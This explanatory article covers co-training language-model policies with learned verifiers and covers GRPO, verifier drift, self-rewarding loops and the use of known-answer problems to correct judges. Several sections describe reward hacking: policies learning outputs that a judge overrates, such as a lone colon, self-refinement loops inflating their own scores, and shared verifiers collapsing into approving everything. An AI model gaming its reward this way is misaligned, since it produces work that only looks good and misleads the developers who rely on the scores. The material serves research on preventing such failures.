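# Mixing known-answer problems into the joint training of a model and its verifier

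## What is trained together, and what does it mean for a verifier to drift?

Co-training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model and the learned judge that scores its answers both change during the same run. With no outside check, the two can settle on scores that no longer reflect the quality of the answers. One remedy is to mix in math and code problems whose answers a simple program can mark right or wrong. Developers can use these marks to reward the model and correct the judge. How well this works, and how much of the training must be checkable (the mixing ratio), depends on the mechanics described below.

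Reinforcement learning starts once a model has learned to predict text. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the model is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the prompt and everything written so far. An answer is a series of these choices, and training adjusts the policy so that its answers earn more reward.

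### From scores to updates

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scorer gives each one a number. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory. Group sizes range from 8 answers per prompt in some recent work to 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

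The size of the push on answer i is its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1, and the update raises the probability of every token in the first and fourth answers and lowers it in the other two. If only one of the four is right, its advantage rises to about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule for right-or-wrong rewards: the advantage of a correct answer is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. A single correct answer among 16 therefore has an advantage of almost 3.9.

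If all four answers get the same reward, whether 1 or 0, every numerator is zero, and so is every advantage (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). The policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened 28 to 45% of the time on math problems, with models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's "advantage collapse" refers to this loss of signal, whereas "collapse" below means a fall in quality.

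When a learned judge gives almost equal scores, such as 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, dividing by their tiny standard deviation produces the same advantages as rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. A difference of 0.01, which may be just noise, then affects the policy update as much as a real mistake would. Some variants of GRPO drop the division for reasons like this, but the standard formula keeps it.

Every update also moves the policy further from where it began. This is policy drift, and researchers usually measure it by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Many recipes subtract a penalty proportional to it, partly to stop the policy from producing gibberish that happens to score well. The penalty's coefficient is a design choice, which DeepSeek set at 0.04 and He and colleagues set at zero.

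### Checkers, verifiers and their two kinds of error

For math and code, the scorer can be a checker, a fixed program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs the submitted code against tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and hard for the policy to manipulate. Tasks that a checker can score are known-answer problems. Most of what people ask of a language model is open-ended tasks, which a checker can't score. No program can decide whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone or whether advice about a lease is sound, and the reference answer, if one exists, is only one of many good answers.

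The standard way around the gap is to train a verifier, a learned model that scores answers. Papers also call it a reward model, a judge or a critic. In the classic version, it learns from human preferences between pairs of answers. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares training with a checker to training with a verifier. The objective is the same in both, except that the checker's verdict replaces the verifier's score. Some developers give the verifier a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, but a model still has to apply the rubric to produce a reward.

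Verifiers are useful even in math, because rule-based checkers are brittle. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that "2 hours" and "120 minutes" are the same answer, but a rule that compares strings will mark one of them wrong. Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) counted both errors on a benchmark with 549 correct and 549 incorrect math answers. A widely used rule-based checker rejected 204 of the correct answers and accepted 15 of the wrong ones. A small language model used as a judge rejected only 6 correct answers but accepted 58 wrong ones.

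Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found the same pattern, with exceptions. Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. One measure of how much of the training signal survives is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which assumes that errors are random. By that measure, the judge in Hong and colleagues' count does much better than the rule, 0.88 against 0.60. But errors are not always random. Some judges approve a response that consists of a single colon, and a policy can learn to write colons. The square-root rule makes this worse once the policy finds such an answer, because it reinforces rare accepted answers most strongly. An ordinary false negative only withholds credit, so a judge's false positives are usually more dangerous in training, even when there are fewer of them.

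### Why a frozen verifier goes stale

A verifier is trained on a particular collection of answers, but as the policy changes, the verifier has to score answers unlike any in that collection. DeepSeek's researchers noted in 2024 that an old reward model "may not be sufficient" for the current policy, and they tried retraining it on fresh samples from the policy plus 10% of older data. *EvoRS* (2026) argues more generally that on open-ended tasks, each policy update changes the distribution of answers the reward system must score, so the system can't be left unchanged throughout training.

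In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected an agent's failures early, midway and late in training, had another model diagnose each one, and mapped the diagnoses. The dominant errors changed from phase to phase in all four test environments, which included web shopping and simulated science experiments. They then froze the critic, a model that writes advice on each attempt, and left the rest of the method unchanged. Scores fell by 6.0 points on average for a 7-billion-parameter policy. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, the paper reports a drop of 9.25, although the difference calculated from its own rows is 8.3. In the science environment, the frozen critic did worse than no critic. The critic only gives advice, and a separate fixed scorer sets the rewards, so the experiment is evidence about stale feedback in general more than about stale scores.

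Hong and colleagues tested what happens when the verifier is not updated during training. Their verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and it was right about 89% of the time on the benchmark before training began. With the verifier frozen, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while accuracy on held-out math problems fell, which is striking because the verifier could see the correct answer. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of two small policies in the study, finished at an average of 24.8% over five benchmarks, down from 38.5% before training. The other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, also lost heavily, but its printed average (38.91) does not match the five scores beside it, which average 29.17. When the team kept updating the verifier, the Llama model reached 42.7%. It reached 42.2% with the rule-based checker alone, so updating fixed the learned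 verifier's failure but added little to what the rules could do.

### Two ways to arrange co-training

In the first layout, the policy and the verifier are separate models. Hong and colleagues update the policy and then the verifier within each training step. *RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, alternates between a set number of policy steps and a set number of verifier steps. Separate models need more memory, but a developer can freeze, inspect or roll back one without changing the other.

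In the second layout, one model is both policy and verifier. *URPO* (2025) describes a separate reward model as a "static referee" and instead has the policy score answers itself, as another text-generation task, on a mixture of checkable reasoning, open-ended prompts and human preference data. *SPARK* (2025) trains the same model as a judge, reusing answers that a checker has already marked. Every update in this layout affects both roles. *CAFE* (2026), a search-agent system whose two roles share all their parameters, alternates between the roles, and each update to one also changes the other's training data.

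Both layouts keep the verifier adapted to the policy, but neither guarantees that the two stay accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt too closely to each other without external grounding can develop shared shortcuts.

### Drift, saturation and collapse on a plot

Detecting that problem takes two measurements. The learned reward is the verifier's own score. The gold reward is the best independent measure of quality available. For math this is a checker, and for writing it is perhaps a panel of people or a much stronger judge. The gold reward can also be wrong, as in runs Gupta and Joshi describe where the policy's outputs fooled the stronger judge too.

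Verifier drift is a growing gap during training between the learned reward and the gold reward, scaled so that they start at the same value. In a healthy run, both rise and stay close. When the verifier drifts, the learned reward most often keeps rising while the gold reward levels off or falls, which is the pattern that false positives produce. The gold reward can also end up above the learned reward if the policy finds good answers in a style that the verifier rejects.

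In saturation, the learned and gold lines both go flat. Quality stops improving as training continues, often because nearly every answer gets the same high score and the scores within a group no longer have a useful spread. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when saturation persists, the system stops training the policy and trains the model that writes the scoring rubrics, with the aim of getting scores that separate answers again. It goes back to the policy once the rubric writer's own reward stops improving. In collapse, the gold line falls during training, sometimes to near zero, while the learned line may stay at its ceiling. Hong and colleagues' frozen verifier produced a collapse of this sort, in a run that would have looked successful on a chart of the learned reward alone.

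Neither line shows policy drift, so it needs a third curve, usually KL divergence from the starting model. A large value is not necessarily bad, because a policy that has learned a lot has also moved far from that model.

A gap between the lines can have two causes, which can occur together in co-training. The policy may have begun producing kinds of answers that the verifier always judged poorly, or updates may have changed the verifier's standards. Rescoring a fixed set of old answers helps to tell these apart. Hong and colleagues did this throughout their run and found that the updated verifier's accuracy stayed at about 89.7%, varying by less than half a point. That rules out damage to its judgement of the old answers, but is weak evidence of how well it judged the policy's newest ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore want researchers to report error rates on the policy's own outputs at the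 start and end of training.

### One known answer, two uses

A known answer can be used as a reward for the policy or as a training label for the verifier. *RL Tango* does both with the same math problem. The policy writes a solution, and a checker compares the final answer with the reference. The verifier then reads the solution and gives its own verdict. The policy gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct, and the verifier gets 1 if its verdict agrees with the checker's.

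| Policy's answer | Verifier's verdict | Policy's reward from the checker | Verifier's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Correct" | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | "Incorrect" (false negative) | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | "Correct" (false positive) | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row shows why the two must stay apart: a failed solution can be a perfectly good lesson for the verifier. (The full method also pays the policy for each reasoning step that the verifier approves, and the verifier for keeping to a format.)

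Labels create a class-imbalance problem that rewards do not. Early in the *RL Tango* runs, most solutions were wrong, so the verifier could earn nearly all the available reward by always answering "incorrect", and it soon did. *RL Tango* fixed this by weighting each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions with the same label. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

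Other systems use known answers to train either the policy or the verifier directly, but not both. In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a checker rewards the policy and there is no learned verifier. In Hong and colleagues' system, the checker's verdicts help train the verifier, which sets the policy's reward. The difference matters most in a mixed run, where a checker scores the math and a learned verifier scores the writing. If the policy and the verifier are separate models and the known answers are used only to reward the policy, the policy may get better at math while the verifier that scores its essays receives no correction.

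When one model both solves problems and judges solutions, it is harder to separate training the solver from training the verifier, because a reward for solving a problem also changes the parameters used for judging. Conversely, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model only to judge solutions, with labels from a checker, made it better at producing them.

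## What happens when a learned verifier trains with no outside answers?

The simplest way to co-train without known answers is to have one model write answers, score them, and learn from its own scores. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a well-known loop of this kind with Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Both the model's answers and its scoring improved. Researchers have since mostly studied how long such gains last and what happens to the verifier afterwards.

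### The self-rewarding loop

Human judgement enters this loop once, at the start. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. To make the grading examples, they had an earlier version of the model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept the grades that put the answers in the same order as people did. One round of the loop then goes as follows:

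1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts that resemble the human-written ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It grades every answer three times, and the average is the score.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt become a pair, unless their scores tie.
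5. The model trains on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser and needs no separate reward model.

The updated model both writes and grades the answers in the next round. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the model after training on human data alone, so only two rounds used the model's own scores.

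| | Human data only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to the first model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday prompts on which GPT-4 decides whether the model's answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's.

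The second row was surprising because the model's grades agreed with people more often after each round, even though no new grading examples entered the loop. Yuan and colleagues suspect that grading is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading. The two rounds together added only 3 points, though, while the 1,630 human grading examples had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began. People wrote the answers in this test, so the figures don't show how well the model graded its own answers, which kept getting longer.

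Answer length could affect the win rate because GPT-4 decides it, and language models tend to prefer long answers when they grade. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and their judgments favored the same models as GPT-4's. The training loop also relied slightly on an outside model, since they used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each run.

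### Later rounds

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to saturate, but two rounds were too few to show it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes four rounds with a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The plain self-rewarding loop, with a correction for length, had win rates of 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% after successive rounds. The third round added 4.5 points and the fourth only 0.6. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because it comes from one training run and chance alone can move a win rate on 805 prompts by a point or two.

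The team hypothesizes that the grades in the plain loop stop being good enough to learn from because the loop trains the model to write but never to grade. Their remedy gives the model a third role, comparing two of its own gradings of the same answer and picking the more accurate one. The winning and losing gradings then become training pairs for the grader. With this role added, the model reached 39.4% after four rounds. However, the team trained the grader only in the first two rounds, and most of the 4-point gap over the plain loop opened in the fourth, when both loops were training only the writer. Better grades may take time to help, or the last measurement may be noisy, and a single run can't show which.

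The length correction is also a piece of outside knowledge. Among answers with near-top scores, the loop picks the shortest as the winner, and among those with near-bottom scores, it picks the longest as the loser. Without this rule, answers grew longer with every round. The researchers knew of an error in the verifier and wrote a fixed rule to counter it, which the loop could not have done itself.

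*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that gains can also shrink after several rounds in models of about 7 billion parameters, and it too offers a hypothesis about the cause. When two answers are equally good, the loop still has to pick a winner, and DPO then trains the model on that arbitrary choice as if it were certain. The updated model grades the next round, so these arbitrary preferences carry over and accumulate over several rounds.

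Their remedy is to ask for a second opinion from the previous round's model. If C is the rate at which the two models' rankings agree, the training loss becomes:

loss = C × (DPO loss for the chosen order) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss for the reverse order)

With C at 1, this is ordinary DPO. With C at 0.5, the two terms balance when the model has no preference between the answers, which is correct if they are equally good. But the second judgment comes from the grader's immediate predecessor, so if both models make the same mistake, the method counts it as agreement and trains on it at full weight.

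*DRIFT* (2025) describes a related problem, in which the chosen and rejected answers can become so similar that the pairs carry little information. Temporal Self-Rewarding responds by using past and future versions of the model to separate the two. *Progress or Regress?* (2024), a study of "self-improvement reversal", also trains a model repeatedly on its own outputs, but its DPO step pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. That requires knowing which answers are correct, so a reversal in that loop isn't evidence of a drifting verifier.

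### Scores that rise while quality does not

Two studies from 2024 ran the loop without training. A model writes something, criticizes it, revises it, and repeats, but its parameters never change. Any gap that opens between its scores and the text's real quality must then come from how it selects and judges its own text.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score. In their translation tests, scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, and the model accepted a revision only if its own score went up. A human rater marked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations before refinement and 50 after ten rounds. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, while the human scores did not measurably improve. In one case, GPT-4 mistranslated a sentence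 about mice that used to have diabetes, writing that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Two revisions later, the mistake remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's own score had risen from −11 to 0.

The acceptance rule explains much of this. A revision is accepted if it is better or if the model overrates it. When the model can't produce a better translation, it overrates every revision it accepts. Picking the best of many candidates, as self-rewarding loops do, has the same effect. Llama 2 7B's self-bias in grading its own translations rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. When Xu and colleagues replaced the self-criticism with a metric that used a reference translation to identify the location, type and severity of each error, the translations improved and the self-bias fell.

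In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, with the same model as author and judge. Three annotators, from a pool of 23 with humanities backgrounds, graded each essay using the models' rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the model could grade these essays tolerably well when it wasn't part of the exchange. The gap between the first judge's scores and the human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers.

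More capable models did better in both studies. Human scores for GPT-4's essays rose by the later rounds, although GPT-4 still scored them too high. Llama 2 70B's self-bias levelled off after five rounds, while that of the smaller versions got worse. These models are now old, and neither study trained anything. By 2026, researchers were running such loops with reinforcement learning, where every overrated answer also changes the model.

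### A verifier that approves everything

In *Soft-SVeRL*, a team at Cohere trained a model on prompts with constraints such as "write exactly three bullet points" or "do not use this word". A strong model turns each prompt into a checklist, a verifier answers yes or no to each item, and the reward depends on how many items pass. A program can check the constraints exactly, which let the team track the gold reward, but they did not use it in these training runs. They measured progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints of the same kind.

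The method worked with a separate, stronger verifier. Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 73.9% to 85.0% on IFEval in 500 steps, close to the 88.9% it reached with the program as its reward. When the team instead used one set of parameters for both policy and verifier, with no safeguards, the model's score fell to 55.1% by step 400, about 19 points below where it started.

The team calls the failure always-yes collapse: the verifier says yes to almost every item, whether or not the answer meets it. To see how sharing parameters invites this, write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y and R(y) for the score that the same model assigns to it. Training raises the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all answers. Both factors depend on the same parameters, so the product rule gives the gradient two parts:

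gradient = Σ R(y) × ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) × ∇R(y)

When a model trains to raise its verifier's score, the gradient has two parts. One makes high-scoring answers more likely, as intended, and the other makes the verifier score existing answers higher. The second part is zero if the verifier is separate from the model. If they share weights, ordinary training doesn't favor the first part, and saying yes is probably easier to learn than checking an answer, for example by counting its bullet points. Once every answer in a GRPO group gets a full score, the reward no longer corrects the model.

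The team names shared blind spots as the second cause. The answers that come most easily to a model may also be the ones it is most likely to overrate. Another experiment helps separate the two causes. When the verifier was a fixed copy of the starting policy, IFEval was 73.83% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. A weak verifier with the policy's own blind spots neither helped nor harmed the policy. The large loss came when the verifier's parameters changed along with the policy's, although that run was also twice as long.

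### A verifier that rejects everything

Some training loops replace the verifier's score with a vote. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers a math problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every solution that reaches it earns a reward. Most of the rewards can be right even when the label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, but among 64 solutions, 10 give 9, 5 give 7, and the other 49 are scattered over many other values. The label is then 9, but the 49 scattered solutions correctly earn nothing, so 77% of the reward decisions are right.

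That protection depends on the answers being scattered, and training makes them converge because the reward favors agreement. If 60 of the 64 solutions end up with the wrong answer 9, only 4 of the rewards are right. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL* and measured it with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model. Under TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of problems with a correct label stayed near 70%.

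As a baseline for their own method, Pan and colleagues trained a verifier on voted labels by combining TTRL with PAG, an existing recipe in which the model solves a problem, judges its own solution, and revises it if the verdict is "wrong". On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the verifier came to reject almost everything, accepting almost no correct solutions and rejecting nearly 100% of wrong ones. Accuracy after revision dropped from about 45% to almost nothing, and then first-attempt accuracy collapsed too. A verifier that rejects almost everything lowers accuracy because each rejection triggers a revision, so the model rewrites right answers along with wrong ones.

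Pan and colleagues trace the collapse to imbalanced training data. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to look alike, while wrong solutions vary widely, so the verifier overfits to the wrong ones. The verifier in *RL Tango* developed the same bias with true labels from a checker, so known answers would not have prevented this failure without some way of balancing the labels.

### A verifier that learns from its own labels

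A frozen verifier can go stale, and a shared one can inflate its scores. One compromise is to freeze the verifier while the policy trains for a while, then update it on the policy's latest outputs. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tried this with image generators that can also interpret images. Their reward is the strength of the model's "yes" when asked whether a picture matches its prompt. As independent measures, they used a panel of three public models that predict which images people prefer, and two benchmarks not used in training, GenEval and DPG-Bench.

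They first compared a frozen verifier with one that shared the policy's changing parameters. In both cases the verifier's scores rose while the panel's fell. The policy lost 7.6 points on GenEval with the frozen verifier and 9.4 with the shared one, so most of the damage didn't depend on the verifier changing. The policy had learned to produce pictures that the verifier overrated, which looked coherent and varied but didn't match the prompt. For example, one showed a van instead of a white truck, and another showed a cat facing the viewer instead of looking out of the window.

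Sharing parameters with the policy also made the verifier worse at telling good images from bad ones. Chen and Pan tested this throughout the run on a fixed set of images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the frozen verifier stayed at 0.812, while the shared one dropped to 0.630. Their algorithm treats the reward as a constant, which removes the second part of the gradient above, but the policy's updates still changed the verifier because both roles use the same parameters.

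Chen and Pan also tried a closed loop that did not fail this way. They based the reward on how well the model could remove noise from its own images, which involves no judgement about the prompt. GenEval scores hardly changed, whether the parameters were shared or frozen, but the images became less varied.

The frozen verifier's rank correlation with the panel on the policy's current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. So Chen and Pan trained the policy in five rounds of 2,000 steps and updated the verifier between rounds on the policy's current images, using the verifier's own labels. The correlation recovered briefly after each update and then fell again, and its peak after an update dropped from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth.

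Refreshing failed because the verifier labeled the new images using its existing judgments. If the verifier overrates a certain kind of picture, its labels repeat the error, and the update reinforces it just as the policy is making more of those pictures. Hong and colleagues' verifier was updated using a checker's verdicts, and it kept its accuracy.

### Loops that stayed stable

The case for known answers has to deal with the loops that researchers stabilized without them. *Soft-SVeRL* looks like one at first. A table in the paper lists it as needing neither gold answers nor a fixed external judge. Its remedy for always-yes collapse has three parts:

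- **Several votes per item.** The verifier judges each checklist item up to eight times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- **Training for the verifier.** Some of its training examples come from a fixed set with known labels. Others come from the current policy, and the verifier labels these itself, but only when its votes lean clearly one way. With eight votes, six or more yeses make a positive example, three or fewer make a negative one, and four or five make none.
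- **A penalty on yes votes.** It applies to answers that failed at least one item, and it makes the verifier less likely to say yes about them.

After 100 steps, a version with the known labels, three votes and a strong penalty scored 74.8%, up from 73.9% before training. A weaker penalty gave 75.6%. This makes sense because the penalty also applies to correct yeses, such as the four earned by an answer that meets four items out of five. Adding the self-labeled examples gave 76.3%, and going from three votes to eight gave 77.0%.

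These four runs all used the examples with known labels, and the team lists this dependence as a limitation. The "no gold answers" in their table covers only final answers to the training prompts, not the labels that train the verifier. So the result supports using known answers, even though the policy's rewards never come from them. The evidence of stability is also limited, since the protected loops ran for only 100 steps and the unprotected one took 400 to lose its 19 points. The best protected loop gained about 3 points, while a stronger separate verifier gave 11 in a longer run.

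Chen and Pan's repair uses another kind of outside information, scores from an external panel. They let the verifier change with the policy for 250 steps and then freeze a copy of it, which alone supplies the internal reward from then on. The shared version keeps changing, and they compare its scores with the frozen copy's. When the two diverge, the panel scores the three images in the group whose scores have inflated most, and its scores replace the verifier's. The panel's scores also help to correct those of the other images. With the panel scoring only one image in 16, this method significantly beat a system in which an external judge scored every image, on both benchmarks and with both generators that they tested. At one in 32, it still scored higher in all four comparisons.

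No checker is involved here, and no image has a known right answer. The panel consists of learned models that make their own errors, but it is independent of the policy, because training the policy doesn't change the panel and the policy shares at most some of the panel's blind spots. This is encouraging for open-ended tasks, although the evidence comes from images, where good preference models already exist.

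CoVerRL is the real counterexample, because it trains without outside labels or judges. The model writes 32 solutions to a math problem, and the most common answer becomes a draft label. Acting as verifier, the model then checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If half or more of the verdicts are negative, the system discards the problem. Otherwise the model trains on the label. The verifier learns from the same problem, with the majority solutions as examples of "correct" and an equal number of verdicts on the rarest answer as examples of "incorrect". The model also practices revising solutions that the verifier rejected.

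The equal numbers are meant to keep the verifier from collapsing into rejecting everything, since always rejecting earns only half the reward on a balanced set. The discarding rule is a second safeguard, because a verifier that rejected everything would cause every problem to be discarded, which would stop the training instead of spoiling it. CoVerRL differs from Pan and colleagues' failed baseline in both the balance and the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

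The share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88% during training, and more than 90% of the rewards stayed correct. Accuracy after revision, averaged over four benchmarks, was 4.7 to 5.9 points above TTRL's for the three models tested. Updating the verifier mattered, since with a frozen one Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 64.6% of problems at the first attempt on MATH500, a standard test, about the same as TTRL's 65.1% and below the full method's 69.0%. The verifier filtered out only 22% of the wrong solutions at first and nearly 50% later, and it discarded about 5% of the correct ones. A partly reliable verifier was evidently enough, as long as its mistakes differed somewhat from the vote's.

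This evidence comes from a narrow set of problems. A vote needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it wouldn't work for condolence letters, where two good responses have no common answer to count. CoVerRL's training problems come from the MATH dataset, so they are known-answer problems with the answers hidden. The vote must also be right fairly often. The draft labels were about 75% correct from the start, but on AIME 2024, a much harder contest, the same small model begins at 3.8% accuracy. Training on problems like those would give the verifier many wrong solutions labeled "correct". The scatter that protects the policy's rewards in TTRL would not protect these labels.

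Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a theoretical argument that such loops can succeed. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Each round looks for a new model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the old one, with β controlling how far it may move. The best solution is to raise every answer's probability to the power 1 + β, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

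If β is 1 and three answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round and 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. Each round raises the probability of the answer that was already most likely. Fu and colleagues track this with the policy condition number, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. In the example, it falls from 2 to about 1.15 over the two rounds.

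A high starting condition number is a problem for a single round. If the most likely word at each step never has a probability above 0.9, a favorite answer of 100 words has a probability below 1 in 37,000, so the condition number is at least 37,000. Fu and colleagues prove that in some hard cases one round then often fails unless the number of training samples is very large. Over many rounds, however, the effect of the poor start shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls roughly as 1 over the square root of the number of samples per round.

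The proof assumes that the class of models contains the ideal solution to the training objective. It also assumes that the favorite answer's probability stays above some minimum on every prompt in every round, and that the favorite stays ahead of the runner-up by a fixed margin. More importantly, the theory defines failure as the model giving its own favorite answer a probability of one half or less, whether or not that answer is correct. If the right answer in the example is the one that starts at 0.3, the loop drives it towards zero and still counts as a success. This is the consensus trap again, in a setting where the mathematics is exact. The theory's reward is a probability, so it also leaves out loops like Yuan and colleagues', in which the model writes out a grade.

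Still, the theory suggests why such loops often help at first. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, but its most common answer is right on 70% of problems. Training it to give that answer more consistently will raise its accuracy from 50% towards 70%, but no higher, because its most common answer is wrong on the other 30%. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that their own loop did little for mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that it mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

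## How do known-answer problems correct the verifier during training?

Chen and Pan's verifier became outdated again after every refresh because it was learning from its own labels. Known-answer problems supply labels that don't come from the verifier. The policy already has to answer these problems to earn its rewards, so every training step produces new answers that a checker can easily mark.

### The training loop

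A run that mixes both kinds of task repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, some of them known-answer problems and the rest open-ended tasks.
2. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt.
3. Run the checker on the answers to known-answer problems, and have the verifier score the answers to open-ended tasks.
4. Update the policy, using the checker's marks and the verifier's scores as rewards.
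5. Train the verifier on the answers that the checker has just marked, using the marks as labels.
6. Return to step 1 with the new policy and the new verifier.

Step 5 corrects the verifier, and ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks omits this step. Several of the studies below train only on known-answer problems, which makes the verifier's errors easy to measure.

The verifier usually learns through one of two losses. One looks at single answers. Let v be the probability that the verifier gives to an answer being correct, and y the checker's mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The cross-entropy loss is:

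L = −[y × log v + (1 − y) × log(1 − v)]

For a right answer this reduces to −log v, which is near zero when v is near 1 and grows without limit as v falls towards 0. For a wrong answer it is −log(1 − v), which is largest when the verifier confidently accepts the answer.

The other loss compares a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. If s is the verifier's raw score, which can be any number, the loss is:

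L = −log σ(s_right − s_wrong), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The verifier's loss on a known-answer problem is small when the right answer scores well above the wrong one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a batch has four prompts and the policy writes four answers to each.

| Prompt | Checker's marks | Labels for single answers | Right-wrong pairs |
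|---|---|---|---|
| Math problem A | Right, right, wrong, wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Math problem B | All right | 4 | 0 |
| Math problem C | All wrong | 4 | 0 |
| A condolence letter | None | 0 | 0 |

A problem with r right answers out of n yields r × (n − r) pairs, so B and C yield none. The policy learns nothing from them either. All the pairs come from problem A:

| Answer to A | Checker | Verifier's raw score s | Probability v = σ(s) | Cross-entropy loss |
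|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Right | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Wrong | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.70 |
| 4 | Wrong | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The verifier gives its highest probability to answer 3, which is wrong. If the verifier's probabilities had set the rewards, GRPO would have given answer 3 an advantage of about +1.08, higher than that of either right answer. With the checker's marks as rewards, its advantage is −1. Answer 3 also accounts for more than half of the cross-entropy loss, so the verifier's update mostly lowers that answer's score. The pair loss has a similar effect, since the two pairs that contain answer 3 have losses of 0.97 and 1.54, while the other two have losses of 0.13 and 0.26.

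The update changes the verifier's parameters, so it may also lower the scores of other answers that resemble answer 3. The method depends on this effect for the letter, but whether it occurs is a separate empirical question.

### Kimi K2's critic

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, describes a loop of this kind. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trains the model to judge answers, using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model acts as both actor and critic. As the actor, it writes several answers to a general prompt, and as the critic, it ranks them by comparing two at a time against written rubrics. Moonshot also "continuously update[s] the critic" using the current policy's answers to prompts with verifiable rewards.

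Moonshot intends these updates to carry objective signals from verifiable tasks into the critic's judgement of tasks that have none, and to keep the critic's standards in step with the changing policy.

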